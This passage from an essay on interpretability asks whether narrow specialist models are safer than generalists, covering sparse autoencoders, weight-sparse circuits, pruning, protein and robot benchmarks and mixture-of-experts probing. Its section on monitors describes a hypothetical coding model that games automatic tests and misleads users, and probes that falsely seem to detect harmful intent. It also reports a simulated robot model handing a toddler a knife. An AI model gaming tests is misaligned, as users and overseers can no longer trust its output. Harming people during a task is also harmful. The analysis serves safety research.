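Comparing the two Gemma models gives only a weak test of crowding, because they differ in other ways and the larger one may well have more features active at once. If about as many features are active in both, Gemma-2-9B should have somewhat less interference because its layers are wider. But difference-in-means had almost the same average scores in the smaller and larger models, at 0.947 and 0.938 for detection, and 0.238 and 0.240 for steering. The choice of layer made more difference. In the larger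 model, the steering score was 0.322 at the earlier layer and 0.158 at the later one.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the original comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They matched units in Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders to topic tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums and chose a separate steering strength for each unit. For several forums, the units steered about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The units were still less effective than prompting.

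This shows that part of the earlier failure came from bad descriptions and badly chosen steering strengths. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 of the best matches between a unit and a tag, after removing units that seemed unlikely to affect the output. A safety team usually starts with a behaviour it wants to control, and a suitable unit may not exist. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering a feature as "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production.

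The success of prompting weakens the case for specialists. Its average score rose with model size, from 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B. Prompting works because the model understands instructions and has learned to follow them, which takes a broad range of concepts. A chemistry model that has never learned ordinary language can't follow a request to be cautious. Prompting isn't a secure form of control, since jailbreaks can defeat it, but a narrow model may lose the best steering method in this comparison without gaining a better one.

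### Concepts that nobody named

Probes and difference-in-means require someone to think of the concept and supply examples, so they don't help with the worry Elhage and colleagues raised about features nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features without labels, so they could still be useful despite failing in a probing comparison. However, they also fall short as a list of what a model represents.

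*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) collects several examples of problems with autoencoders. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but an autoencoder with 34 million units had features for only about 60% of them. Autoencoders trained on the same model and data also learn substantially different features if their random starting weights differ. Sometimes one concept is split across several units, or a more specific unit takes over part of a general one, which then fails to activate when it should.

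A good list of features is also hard to tell from a bad one. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A plausible description of a unit is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding feature.

Storing fewer concepts could help more here than it does with named concepts. A list of 1,000 features is easier to complete and check than a list of 10,000, and a missing item should be easier to notice in a subject with good reference books. This hope is reasonable but has little experimental support so far. Even with less interference, researchers would still have to find the features' directions.

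### Narrowing the dictionary instead of the model

A developer who wants a better account of a model's medical knowledge could keep the generalist and train the autoencoder only on medical text. O'Neill and colleagues did this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of the two Gemma models. They compared the results with those from autoencoders of the same dictionary size in GemmaScope, a public collection trained on broad text.

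On medical text, the specialised autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variation in activations. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions also did less damage to the model's predictions. Their remaining error contained less structure that a linear formula could predict, which suggests that they had missed fewer ordinary features. Their units responded to concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste, and fractures of the femur, while many of the GemmaScope units active on the same kind of text responded to common words such as "often" and "get".

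Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because a dictionary trained on medical questions should describe them well. The domain was also narrower than medicine as a whole. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, so the results may not carry over to hospital notes. O'Neill and colleagues say in their discussion that the new features gave more precise steering, but they report no steering experiment, only results on reconstruction and interpretability.

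Still, the experiment improved the description of the model without changing its features or how they overlap, so a good part of the difficulty must have come from spreading a limited dictionary over too many subjects. Training a dictionary for one subject takes much less compute than training a new specialist model, and a developer can train dictionaries for other subjects later.

An autoencoder learns what is active in its training text, so a dictionary trained on medical exams may have no unit for deception even if the model represents it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 example from Kissane and colleagues, in which autoencoders trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while autoencoders trained on chat data did. A hospital that relied on a medical dictionary would need separate probes for safety concepts outside medicine.

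In *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion*, an essay on the same work, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) go further and suggest that models trained on narrower domains might themselves be easier to interpret. They say that the essay is not an evidence-based paper. Their experiment can't support the suggestion, because the model was a generalist throughout.

### Fewer connections instead of fewer concepts

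Another approach is to make a model's weights sparse without narrowing its subject matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

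To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. One was to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other small components, with the connections between them) that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

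The circuit for closing a string is small enough to follow by hand, with 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. When choosing how many brackets to close, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. This is a modest safety benefit, because studying the circuit revealed a failure that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

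All the models in this comparison, both dense and sparse, were trained only on Python code, so in terms of training data they were already specialists. Yet the dense models needed circuits about sixteen times as large as the sparse models did. Narrow training data evidently did not make the dense models' workings simple. A dense generalist might have needed even larger circuits, but the experiment didn't include one.

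Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think these models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading systems. Some components still mixed several concepts, especially in harder tasks.

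One way to avoid this drawback is to use the sparse model as a guide to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models with "bridges", small networks that translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. Researchers would then use the narrow model to explain a generalist rather than to replace it.

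In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They deleted a weight, found the places in a body of text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance there and no more than 25% everywhere else, and it could not apply to more than half the text. For one weight in the Python model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", and it recovered all the lost performance.

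They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule kept working on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Broad text collection | 0.4% |

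The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the rate about sixfold. The dense story model did a little better than the broadly trained Pythia model, which is consistent with narrow data helping, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the two models differ in more than their data. On this limited evidence, making connections sparse improves readability much more than narrowing the training text does.

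Most of the nonzero weights still failed the test. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it calculates. The rules could test only nearby words, so they could not have expressed an idea like deception. Drori, who trained the middle pair, warned in the title of a 2026 post that sparse circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that a circuit can be easy to read without accurately describing what the whole model does.

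### A monitor with nothing to read

A developer who removes concepts to make a model safer may remove the ones that safety tools need. A model that represents only molecules can't refuse a request based on the user's purpose, and a monitor can't read that purpose from its activations. Similarly, a probe can't find a representation of deception in a specialist that doesn't have one.

The defence of specialists is that a model without the concepts a probe needs to detect deception also can't plan a deception. To plan one, a model presumably has to represent what somebody believes and how its output would change that belief.

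The available evidence bears on both arguments only indirectly. Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders lacked refusal features, which shows that a monitoring tool can lack a concept. But the chat data showed that the model did have the feature, so the gap was in the autoencoders' dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did not examine a model that had never learned to refuse.

A more practical danger is that a probe can seem to work when the concept is missing. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A single autoencoder unit scored 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. A probe trained on a chemistry model might similarly pass a test for "harmful intent" by picking up the names of a few dangerous compounds. Its developers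 would then trust a monitor that could not detect unfamiliar threats.

The defence requires evidence that the concept is absent, which neither a failed probe nor a search of the training data can fully provide.

A model can also mislead people without planning to. Suppose a developer rewards a coding specialist for passing automatic tests, and it learns to recognise the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem. Users will believe that its code works. To do this, the model needs concepts of tests and expected outputs, but not of a person with a false belief. A probe for deception might therefore find nothing, while a probe for code that treats test cases specially might work well. A monitor for a specialist should look for the kinds of bad behaviour that occur in the specialist's domain.

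The defence seems strongest for systems like protein-structure models, whose outputs leave little room for strategic behaviour. It is weaker for anything that writes text or code, and it doesn't cover harm that involves no deception, such as a biology model helping someone make a toxin.

A better test would be to train two models of the same width on the same material, but remove descriptions of deception from one model's training data. Researchers could then check whether the model trained without those descriptions was worse at deceiving, and whether probes on it failed or appeared to succeed for the wrong reasons. None of the studies described here includes this test.

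In the meantime, a developer can use a separate model to detect concepts the specialist lacks. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a language model given only the text of each passage, with no access to the first model's activations, detected concepts almost as well as the linear probe (AUROC of 0.929 against 0.940). Such a monitor could flag dangerous-looking requests to a chemistry specialist, but it would have to be a generalist, or at least have learned much more about people than the specialist has.

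## What narrowness costs in capability

The third premise of the safety argument is that a narrow model can do useful work without losing too much capability. A developer can train such a model only on data from its domain, or start with a generalist and remove what the domain doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried both and ran into a different difficulty with each.

### A skill that networks could not learn alone

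Compositional multitask sparse parity is an artificial task designed for studying training on narrow data. Each input is a string of ones and zeros, with a few control bits followed by a longer run of task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of task bits. The answer is the parity of the total number of ones in the sets whose control bits are on, meaning 1 if that number is odd and 0 if it is even. The network must learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit.

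A small version has three control bits and nine task bits. The first control bit goes with the first three task bits, the second with the middle three, and the third with the last three.

| Control bits | Task bits | Ones that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 101 110 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 101 110 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 101 110 100 | 5 | 1 |

Michaud and colleagues call a task atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

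Their main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits in each set. The composite task, with all four control bits on, therefore depended on 16 task bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four atomic tasks and the composite task, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples, even though those samples included five times as many composite examples as the same amount of mixed data.

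The composite task is hard to learn on its own because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance, since the last bit can flip the answer. Training improves a network through small changes that each reduce the error a little, and here almost no such changes exist. The atomic tasks are far easier because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network can calculate the four atomic parities, it can get the composite answer by taking the parity of those four results, without having to find all 16 bits at once.

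A network with two hidden layers can do this in two stages. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded (16 of 40 when the researchers widened the layer to match the deeper network's parameter count). They still did much better than networks trained on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues point out that the mixed data must therefore help in some way besides letting a later layer combine results from an earlier one.

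The extra data that helped in this experiment consisted entirely of the composite skill's own components. A developer who knows the components can include them and still end up with a fairly narrow model, so the experiment is weaker evidence for generalists than it may seem. For most real skills, though, nobody has a list of the components, and broad data lets a developer include them without knowing what they are. For example, a model that reads contracts may need arithmetic, dates and some idea of how business partners fall out, and the last of these is probably easier to learn from novels and newspapers than from contracts.

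Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real domains.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If a model needs breadth only while it is learning, a developer could train a generalist and then delete the parts that aren't needed for the chosen domain. Deleting them would be simple if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks with no task bits in common. Each family had three atomic tasks and their composite. They wanted to keep one composite task and remove the other. They deleted each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the loss on the wanted task, and then pruned (permanently removed) the neurons that had the smallest effect.

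Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, but 1,000 steps of retraining could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too little training to learn the task from nothing, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. But brief retraining could often restore some of the unwanted skill too, even when the researchers had pruned as heavily as the wanted task allowed. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

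Some neurons mattered to both families, so the skills were entangled. This doesn't require superposition, as the rotated layer in the first section showed.

A penalty called the group lasso largely solved the problem in these networks. It takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights and adds up the results over all neurons. If two neurons each have squared weights that sum to 25, each contributes 5 and the penalty is 10. If one neuron had the whole 50 and the other had only zeros, the penalty would be √50, or about 7.1. The network can therefore lower the penalty by concentrating its weights in fewer neurons and setting the weights of the rest to zero.

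Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the wanted task with this penalty. They could then prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and in the network they show, retraining could no longer restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The method erased the unwanted skill and concentrated the wanted one in fewer neurons, rather than sorting the two into separate neurons.

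They next tried MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7% of all digits correctly. They compared pruning this network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger network's output probabilities. Each small network had to reach 97% accuracy. For a given network size, pruning generally needed the least training data. It could also produce smaller networks, since the other methods could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. However, the group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, and pruning heavily at the start and repairing the damage afterwards often worked best.

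### A Python model from Llama

In the experiment closest to a real specialist, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, for the narrow task of predicting the next token in Python files. They removed neurons from the model's MLP layers and reduced its width by removing dimensions from its residual stream, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. In the most heavily pruned versions, they removed either 90% of the width and 90% of the neurons, or half the width and 95% of the neurons.

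Pruning did a lot of damage, but further training on Python repaired it quickly. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models did substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size. The comparison also starts from an existing generalist, so it does not count Llama's original training. A safety policy built on this method would still need somebody to train and guard the generalist.

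In the end, it hardly mattered which parts they removed. Deleting each neuron to test it would have taken too long, so they estimated each part's importance for Python from the slope of the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring parts did less damage at first than removing parts at random, but the difference nearly disappeared after recovery training. In one comparison, which removed half the neurons and a fifth of the width, the randomly pruned model was at a loss of 1.301 when the model pruned by score had recovered to the original loss of about 1.3.

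Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama does not have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. This is plausible, but the scores were less accurate for some parts of the model than for others. In a check on one batch of Python files, the logarithms of the estimated and measured scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Choosing those dimensions by score was therefore close to choosing them at random.

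Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, a gap they acknowledge. A smaller Llama that writes Python well might still retain other knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, or be able to recover it after a little retraining, as the small parity networks did. This matters because removing that other knowledge is the main safety reason for making the model narrow.

No one measured interference in these models either. Removing 90% of the width could leave the remaining features more crowded than before, as in the earlier hypothetical comparison.

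### When other subjects help and when they hurt

Training on one task can improve performance on another (transfer), as training on the atomic parity tasks did, or reduce it. We expect transfer when two tasks can share features, and harm when they need different features and compete for limited space.

In an invented example, two languages need 1,000 features each and share 800 of them, because those 800 concern the world rather than the words. A model of both languages needs 1,200 features. If a developer drops one language, the model needs only 200 fewer features, but it loses half the text from which it could have learned the shared 800, assuming equal amounts of text in each language. With a width of 500, average squared interference falls by about 14% under the earlier formula. Dropping a closely related subject is therefore a poor way to reduce interference, while dropping an unrelated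 one removes more features and loses less transfer.

*ATLAS* (2025) measured both effects among real languages. Its 38-by-38 table shows how much training on one language helps or harms another. It also gives a scaling law for the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model's loss in each language rises as developers add more languages, because the model's capacity is limited. Developers can use this law to work out how many more parameters and how much more data they need when they add languages.

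Whether a specialist or a generalist performs better depends on how much data the domain has, as another invented example shows. Suppose a model's avoidable loss is 1/√D, where D is the amount of useful text in billions of words, plus a penalty for limited size. The penalty is 0.05 for a specialist and 0.10 for a generalist with the same number of parameters, because the generalist divides them among more subjects. The generalist also reads 100 billion words about other subjects. Each of those words counts as 2% of a word from the domain, so they add 2 to D.

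| Text from the domain | Specialist's loss | Generalist's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion words | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 100 billion words | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The generalist does better than the specialist until the domain text reaches a little over 6 billion words, after which the specialist does better. Making the generalist large enough to halve its size penalty would lower its loss in the second row to 0.15, the same as the specialist's. A larger network can therefore make up for interference between subjects, but narrowing a network's scope can't make up for missing data. I suspect this asymmetry explains much of the success of generalists, whose developers have been able to keep making them larger.

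Specialist models can also benefit from breadth within their own domain. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes a protein-design model that combines abilities previously spread across several specialised models. In computational tests, it matched or beat earlier tools at designing enzymes and proteins that bind to other proteins, DNA or small molecules. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* presents a model that designs proteins and achieves state-of-the-art results in predicting their structures. Both models also introduced new methods, so breadth may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the strongest specialists are not the narrowest, and a developer who wanted a model with as few concepts as possible would have to give up some of this progress.

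### Protein design in late 2026

Protein design is a good test of how much capability is lost by keeping a model narrow, because specialists and generalists can now both do it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general language models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. One experiment was about binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do.

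GPT-6.2, the generalist, designed only the binders' shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, an older specialist from the same series as RFdiffusion3, reported 19%. All five targets in OpenAI's experiment had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary.

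GPT-6 models did better in several computational tests:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed structural element | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Docking a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The internal model behind the first result is not public, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. RFdiffusion is also two generations old, so beating it does not show that a generalist has overtaken the best specialists. OpenAI's models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold is known for.

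Newer specialists also have strong results. Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Proteina-Complexa found binders for 68% of 127 targets. GPT-6.2's 10.9% is the share of designs that bound, so the two figures aren't comparable. GPT-6.2 found binders for all five of its targets, with about 64 designs for each. The NVIDIA test used more than a million designs, or nearly 8,000 per target, but it covered many more targets, some of which may have been much harder.

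A generalist can also use specialists as tools. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) discusses a project in which Anthropic's Claude used specialist models to design binders. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. This rate was higher than OpenAI's, but the targets differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tools caused the higher rate.

For protein design, a specialist seems only slightly less capable than a generalist. It is somewhat less convenient, because scientists can describe the shape they want to GPT-6 in ordinary language.

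### Robot control in late 2026

General language models have done surprisingly well at controlling robots, given that they were trained largely on text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks, giving them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes.

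The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The test did not include a specialised robot model, so it does not show whether a specialist would do better.

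Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compares generalists with specialists in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), using an index that combines many benchmarks. In November 2026, general language models held the top two places on the index, ahead of every model with an architecture built for robot control.

Generality may not be the whole reason. Among 21 language models, those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better too, as expected, since they control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, which on Playground's scale multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes that AI companies have been fine-tuning their models for robots, although its public results can't confirm this. If so, part of the best robot controllers' lead comes from specialised training on top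 of a broad model.

They are also slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the top language model finishes about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and costs roughly $12.

Specialists kept an advantage in physical skill in RoboColiseum, a simulated test of slightly older models. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, says that four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a pot but held it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles, and then it lifted the pot steadily. A specialist that can't understand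 instructions would have needed new training data to fix the same problem.

Combining the two kinds of model helped in earlier tests by Anthropic. General models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot.

A generalist's safety training may also carry over badly to a new domain. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation as text, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate is not an estimate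 of how often a robot would do this in a home. A specialised kitchen robot might make the same mistake, and it would have no concept of a toddler to help it avoid doing so unless its developers had included one.

### Which domains suit a specialist

Specialists do best where a domain has plenty of its own data and the inputs and outputs always take the same form. Protein design fits well because biologists have collected protein structures for decades and a design model always produces the same kind of object. The model can also be useful with a low success rate, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and keep the few that work.

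Speed matters more in driving and factory work. A car can't wait several seconds for a decision about a cyclist. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by an MIT researcher, says that language models take a long time to think between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, though it expects both problems to be solvable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that specialised robots already carry passengers and manufacture goods, so narrow systems can do valuable work in these domains.

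Generalists have the advantage when requests vary from day to day, when people make them in ordinary language, or when a domain has too little data of its own. They also suit skills whose components nobody can list in advance, for the reason the parity experiment illustrates. Household work and most office work have several of these characteristics.

The safety argument for specialists is harder to make because narrowness reduces capability most in open-ended work with people, where a developer would most like to be able to inspect a model for deception or harmful intent. It reduces capability least in systems like protein-design models, whose outputs leave little room for deception. A specialist for open-ended work with people would need to understand language, people and their purposes, so it would have many of the concepts its developers had hoped to leave out.

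## Mixture-of-experts models: whether experts are specialists

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token to only a few of its experts. If each expert specialised in one subject, a developer could keep a generalist's abilities and still inspect or edit one subject at a time.

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed training several expert networks, with another network to choose between them, to reduce interference between subtasks. When a single network learns several subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can damage what it has learned about another. Experts have separate weights, so training one doesn't change the others. The interference they describe happens during learning and isn't quite the same as overlap between feature directions, though shared weights can cause both.

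Developers now use the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design mainly for efficiency, since it lets them add parameters without adding much computation per token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten language models with disclosed architectures in a public ranking were all MoE models.

### How a router chooses experts

In most of these models, the experts replace the MLP in each block. Let x be the activations for one token at that point, and let N be the number of experts. The router has a direction rᵢ for each expert and gives that expert the score

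sᵢ = rᵢ·x.

It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)).

Only the k experts with the highest scores run. (Here k counts experts, whereas earlier it counted active features.) Many models rescale the weights of the chosen experts so that they again add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

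y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and their rescaled weights give the output 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). Routing sparsity is k/N, which is one half in this example and much smaller in most real models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, or about 6%.

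Left to itself, training tends to settle on a few favourite experts and neglect the rest. The standard remedy is a load-balancing penalty, which Chaudhari and colleagues write as

αN(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_NP_N),

where fᵢ is the share of inputs sent to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average routing weight, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts and k = 1, the penalty is α × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = α. If one expert received everything with certainty, it would be 4α. The penalty rewards an even spread of tokens and takes no account of what the tokens are about.

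All the experts in a layer read the same activations and add their output back to them. Dividing the MLP into experts therefore doesn't widen those activations, and the minimum overlap between features there still depends on how many features the whole model stores. A probe or steering method that works on the shared activations may gain nothing from the experts. The score rᵢ·x is also a linear reading, so overlapping features can push a token towards an expert that has little to do with it.

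### Less overlap in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to study how using experts affects superposition. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild 20 features, each active 10% of the time and each less important than the one before. The dense network had a width of 6. The MoE network had three experts of width 2 and sent each input to one of them.

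The dense network stored ten features and the MoE network eight. Any two features in the dense network could overlap. In the MoE network, features in different experts never interfered because only one expert ran at a time. Some features within the same expert still overlapped.

Running one expert at a time prevents interference between two features stored in different experts, but the network can rebuild only one of them when both are active. With these settings, about 61% of inputs have at least two active features.

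In separate runs with 100 equally important features, the researchers compared a dense network of width 20 with three MoE networks of the same total width. The dense network reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity, with a loss typically about 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20. But the MoE networks used much less computation, because only four or five of their 20 dimensions were active on any input.

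The dense network had a lower loss because it stored more features than it had dimensions, while the MoE networks stored roughly one feature per dimension. Part of the MoE networks' reduction in overlap therefore came from storing fewer features. The paper suggests that MoE models could be more interpretable without losing performance, but in these experiments that held only approximately, and only with many experts.

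Chaudhari and colleagues also show that, in principle, a large enough MoE network needs no superposition at all. If there is a limit on how many features are ever active together, a designer can build one expert for every possible set of that size, and each expert then has room for every feature it receives. But the number of experts needed grows very quickly, from 190 for 20 features with at most two active to about 75 million for 100 features with at most five active.

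Trained experts specialised less neatly than that. In 100 networks with ten experts each, starting from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature to themselves and 387 had exactly one. The router sent those 387 experts 9.6% of inputs overall, 18% when their feature was active along with others, and 67% when it was the only active feature. Each expert tended to keep the most important of the features its starting weights favoured, so chance played a large part in which expert specialised in what.

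### Cleaner neurons in real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models, six dense and six MoE. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, pieces of LaTeX (a typesetting language), elements of program code, and simple text properties such as containing a digit.

For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained probes on between 1 and 64 neurons, choosing those whose average activity differed most between the two halves. If a single neuron is enough to recognise a concept, the concept probably has its own neuron, whereas if it takes dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

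Probes did better on MoE models than on dense ones, and the gap was largest when the probe used a single neuron. They also did better on models with sparser routing. Probes on Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than probes on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has sparser routing. Probes on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, scored higher than probes on the dense OLMo-7B, so the advantage doesn't come simply from having more total parameters.

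This looks like the toy result repeated at full scale, but two choices in the method probably favour MoE models.

First, Herbst and colleagues report the best result for each concept. For a dense model, they take the best layer, but for an MoE model, they take the best expert in any layer, which gives them far more attempts. They also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so each attempt uses less data. The figures in the table are calculated from the models' published sizes, assuming that the router spreads tokens evenly.

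| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates per concept | Tokens per candidate | Tokens held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 312 | 78 |

When many probes are each tested on few tokens, the best score can be high by luck. Suppose that every probe in both Qwen models had a true accuracy of 80%, and that errors were independent, which real errors are not. The best of 36 probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%. The best of 6,144 probes, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 95%. Choosing the best probe on a separate set of tokens would remove this bias, but Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. The bias grows as routing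 gets sparser, so it could also produce some of the trend across models.

Using routed tokens causes a different problem. The 5,000 tokens are balanced at the start, but an expert that attracts LaTeX superscripts may receive 90 superscripts for every 10 other tokens. Herbst and colleagues mention no rebalancing after routing. They measure F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). A probe that always answers yes would have an F1 of 0.95 on that expert's tokens, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. The expert's neurons may add almost nothing, because the router has already sorted the tokens.

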